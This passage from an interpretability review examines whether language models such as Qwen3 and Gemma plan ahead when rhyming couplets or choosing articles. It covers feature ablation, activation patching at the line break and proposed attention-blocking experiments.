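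Other evidence suggests that models often plan only a short distance ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 begins the second line of a couplet with little sign of planning. As the line nears its end, features that detect this cause attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, models with more than 0.6 billion parameters rhymed less than 20% of the couplets they had originally rhymed correctly. Redirecting five heads away from the end of the first line had a smaller but still substantial effect. Maar and colleagues found that in four examples from Gemma-2-9B, two heads carried 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the middle words, usually towards the end of the line.

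Qwen3 models prepare for some words just before writing them. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Zeroing the features for the planned word lowered the probability of "an" where the model had been right. Where it had been wrong, multiplying those features by five raised the probability, but boosting random features did not.

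This is some of the better ablation evidence for look-ahead in language models. The effect was nearly absent when the right article was "a", the more common choice, which a model can often get right without knowing the noun. But the two groups had different baselines, so part of this difference could come from the scale used to measure the effect. Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly. When they held all other features fixed, the effects became much smaller, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features, including ones that promote the article.

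In a similar task, small models generated phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could compute the number but did not use it to choose the verb before it, so being able to compute the answer is not enough for look-ahead.

### What a null result at the line break leaves open

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, injecting a feature for "around" at the line break made it the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. The injection did not redirect the line's ending. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", kept the original rhyme.

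The small apparent effect on the rhyme came from lines that repeated the injected word, "around". Lines ending in the word's rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 of 720, but among lines that did not contain "around", the number fell from 17 to zero. A study that scores steering by the presence of the injected word or its rhyme should also count rhymes separately in lines without the word.

These features might have been the wrong ones, because Jacopin selected them for their effect on the next word. So Jacopin also replaced Gemma-2-2B's entire activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem that differed only in the preceding rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, which could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning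 in Language Models*, had also found that Gemma-2-2B improvises on a poem that Haiku plans, but that Gemma-2-2B sometimes plans when writing code.

Jacopin describes the Haiku result as "not recovered" in these models, not refuted. That caution is justified, partly because the models are small and look-ahead seems to grow with scale. In all these patching experiments, the original rhyme word was also still in the prompt, and the model could use it when generating the second line. Patching the line break therefore gave the model two conflicting rhymes. If the output followed the rhyme word, the rhyme word had more influence than the line break, but the model might still have been able to use the line break if the rhyme word had been unavailable. The same problem affects Ma and Rui's null results.

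The joint removal that could settle this blocks the second line from reading the first line's last word, the line break, or both. The line break itself must still be able to read the last word, or it would have nothing to store. Three kinds of model would give different results:

| What the second line cannot read | Model that uses only the last word | Model that can use either | Model that uses only the line break |
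|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | Fails to rhyme | Rhymes | Rhymes |
| Line break | Rhymes | Rhymes | Fails to rhyme |
| Both | Fails to rhyme | Fails to rhyme | Fails to rhyme |

Maar and colleagues ran this experiment on Gemma-3-27B. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either position alone, but not when they blocked both, so it can use either one. Blocking one position somewhat reduced how well the middle words led up to the rhyme, which suggests that both contribute to backward planning. The block presumably applied only to the second line. If it had also kept the line break from reading the last word, the model could hardly have rhymed when that word was blocked.

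In Ma and Rui's patching experiments, when the line break and the last word conflicted, Gemma-3-27B usually followed the line break. But the model still rhymes when it can't read the line break, so blocking the line break alone would have hidden its role.

None of these studies reports the same test on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, the large models where patching the line break did nothing. Blocking only the last word would be the most informative condition. If the models still rhymed, and failed only after losing access to the line break too, the information at the line break would be a usable backup. If they failed with only the last word blocked, the readouts would have found information at the line break that the models can't use without the last word. A control should block two other positions in the first line, in case the models fail because their attention has changed.

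Even a usable backup might hold only a copy of the sound to be matched. To test for planning, a researcher could block the model's access to both positions while it writes the first half of the second line, then restore access for the rest. This should not affect a model that improvises, because it needs the rhyme only near the end. If the model plans from the start, it should still rhyme, but the first half of its line should lead less naturally to the ending.
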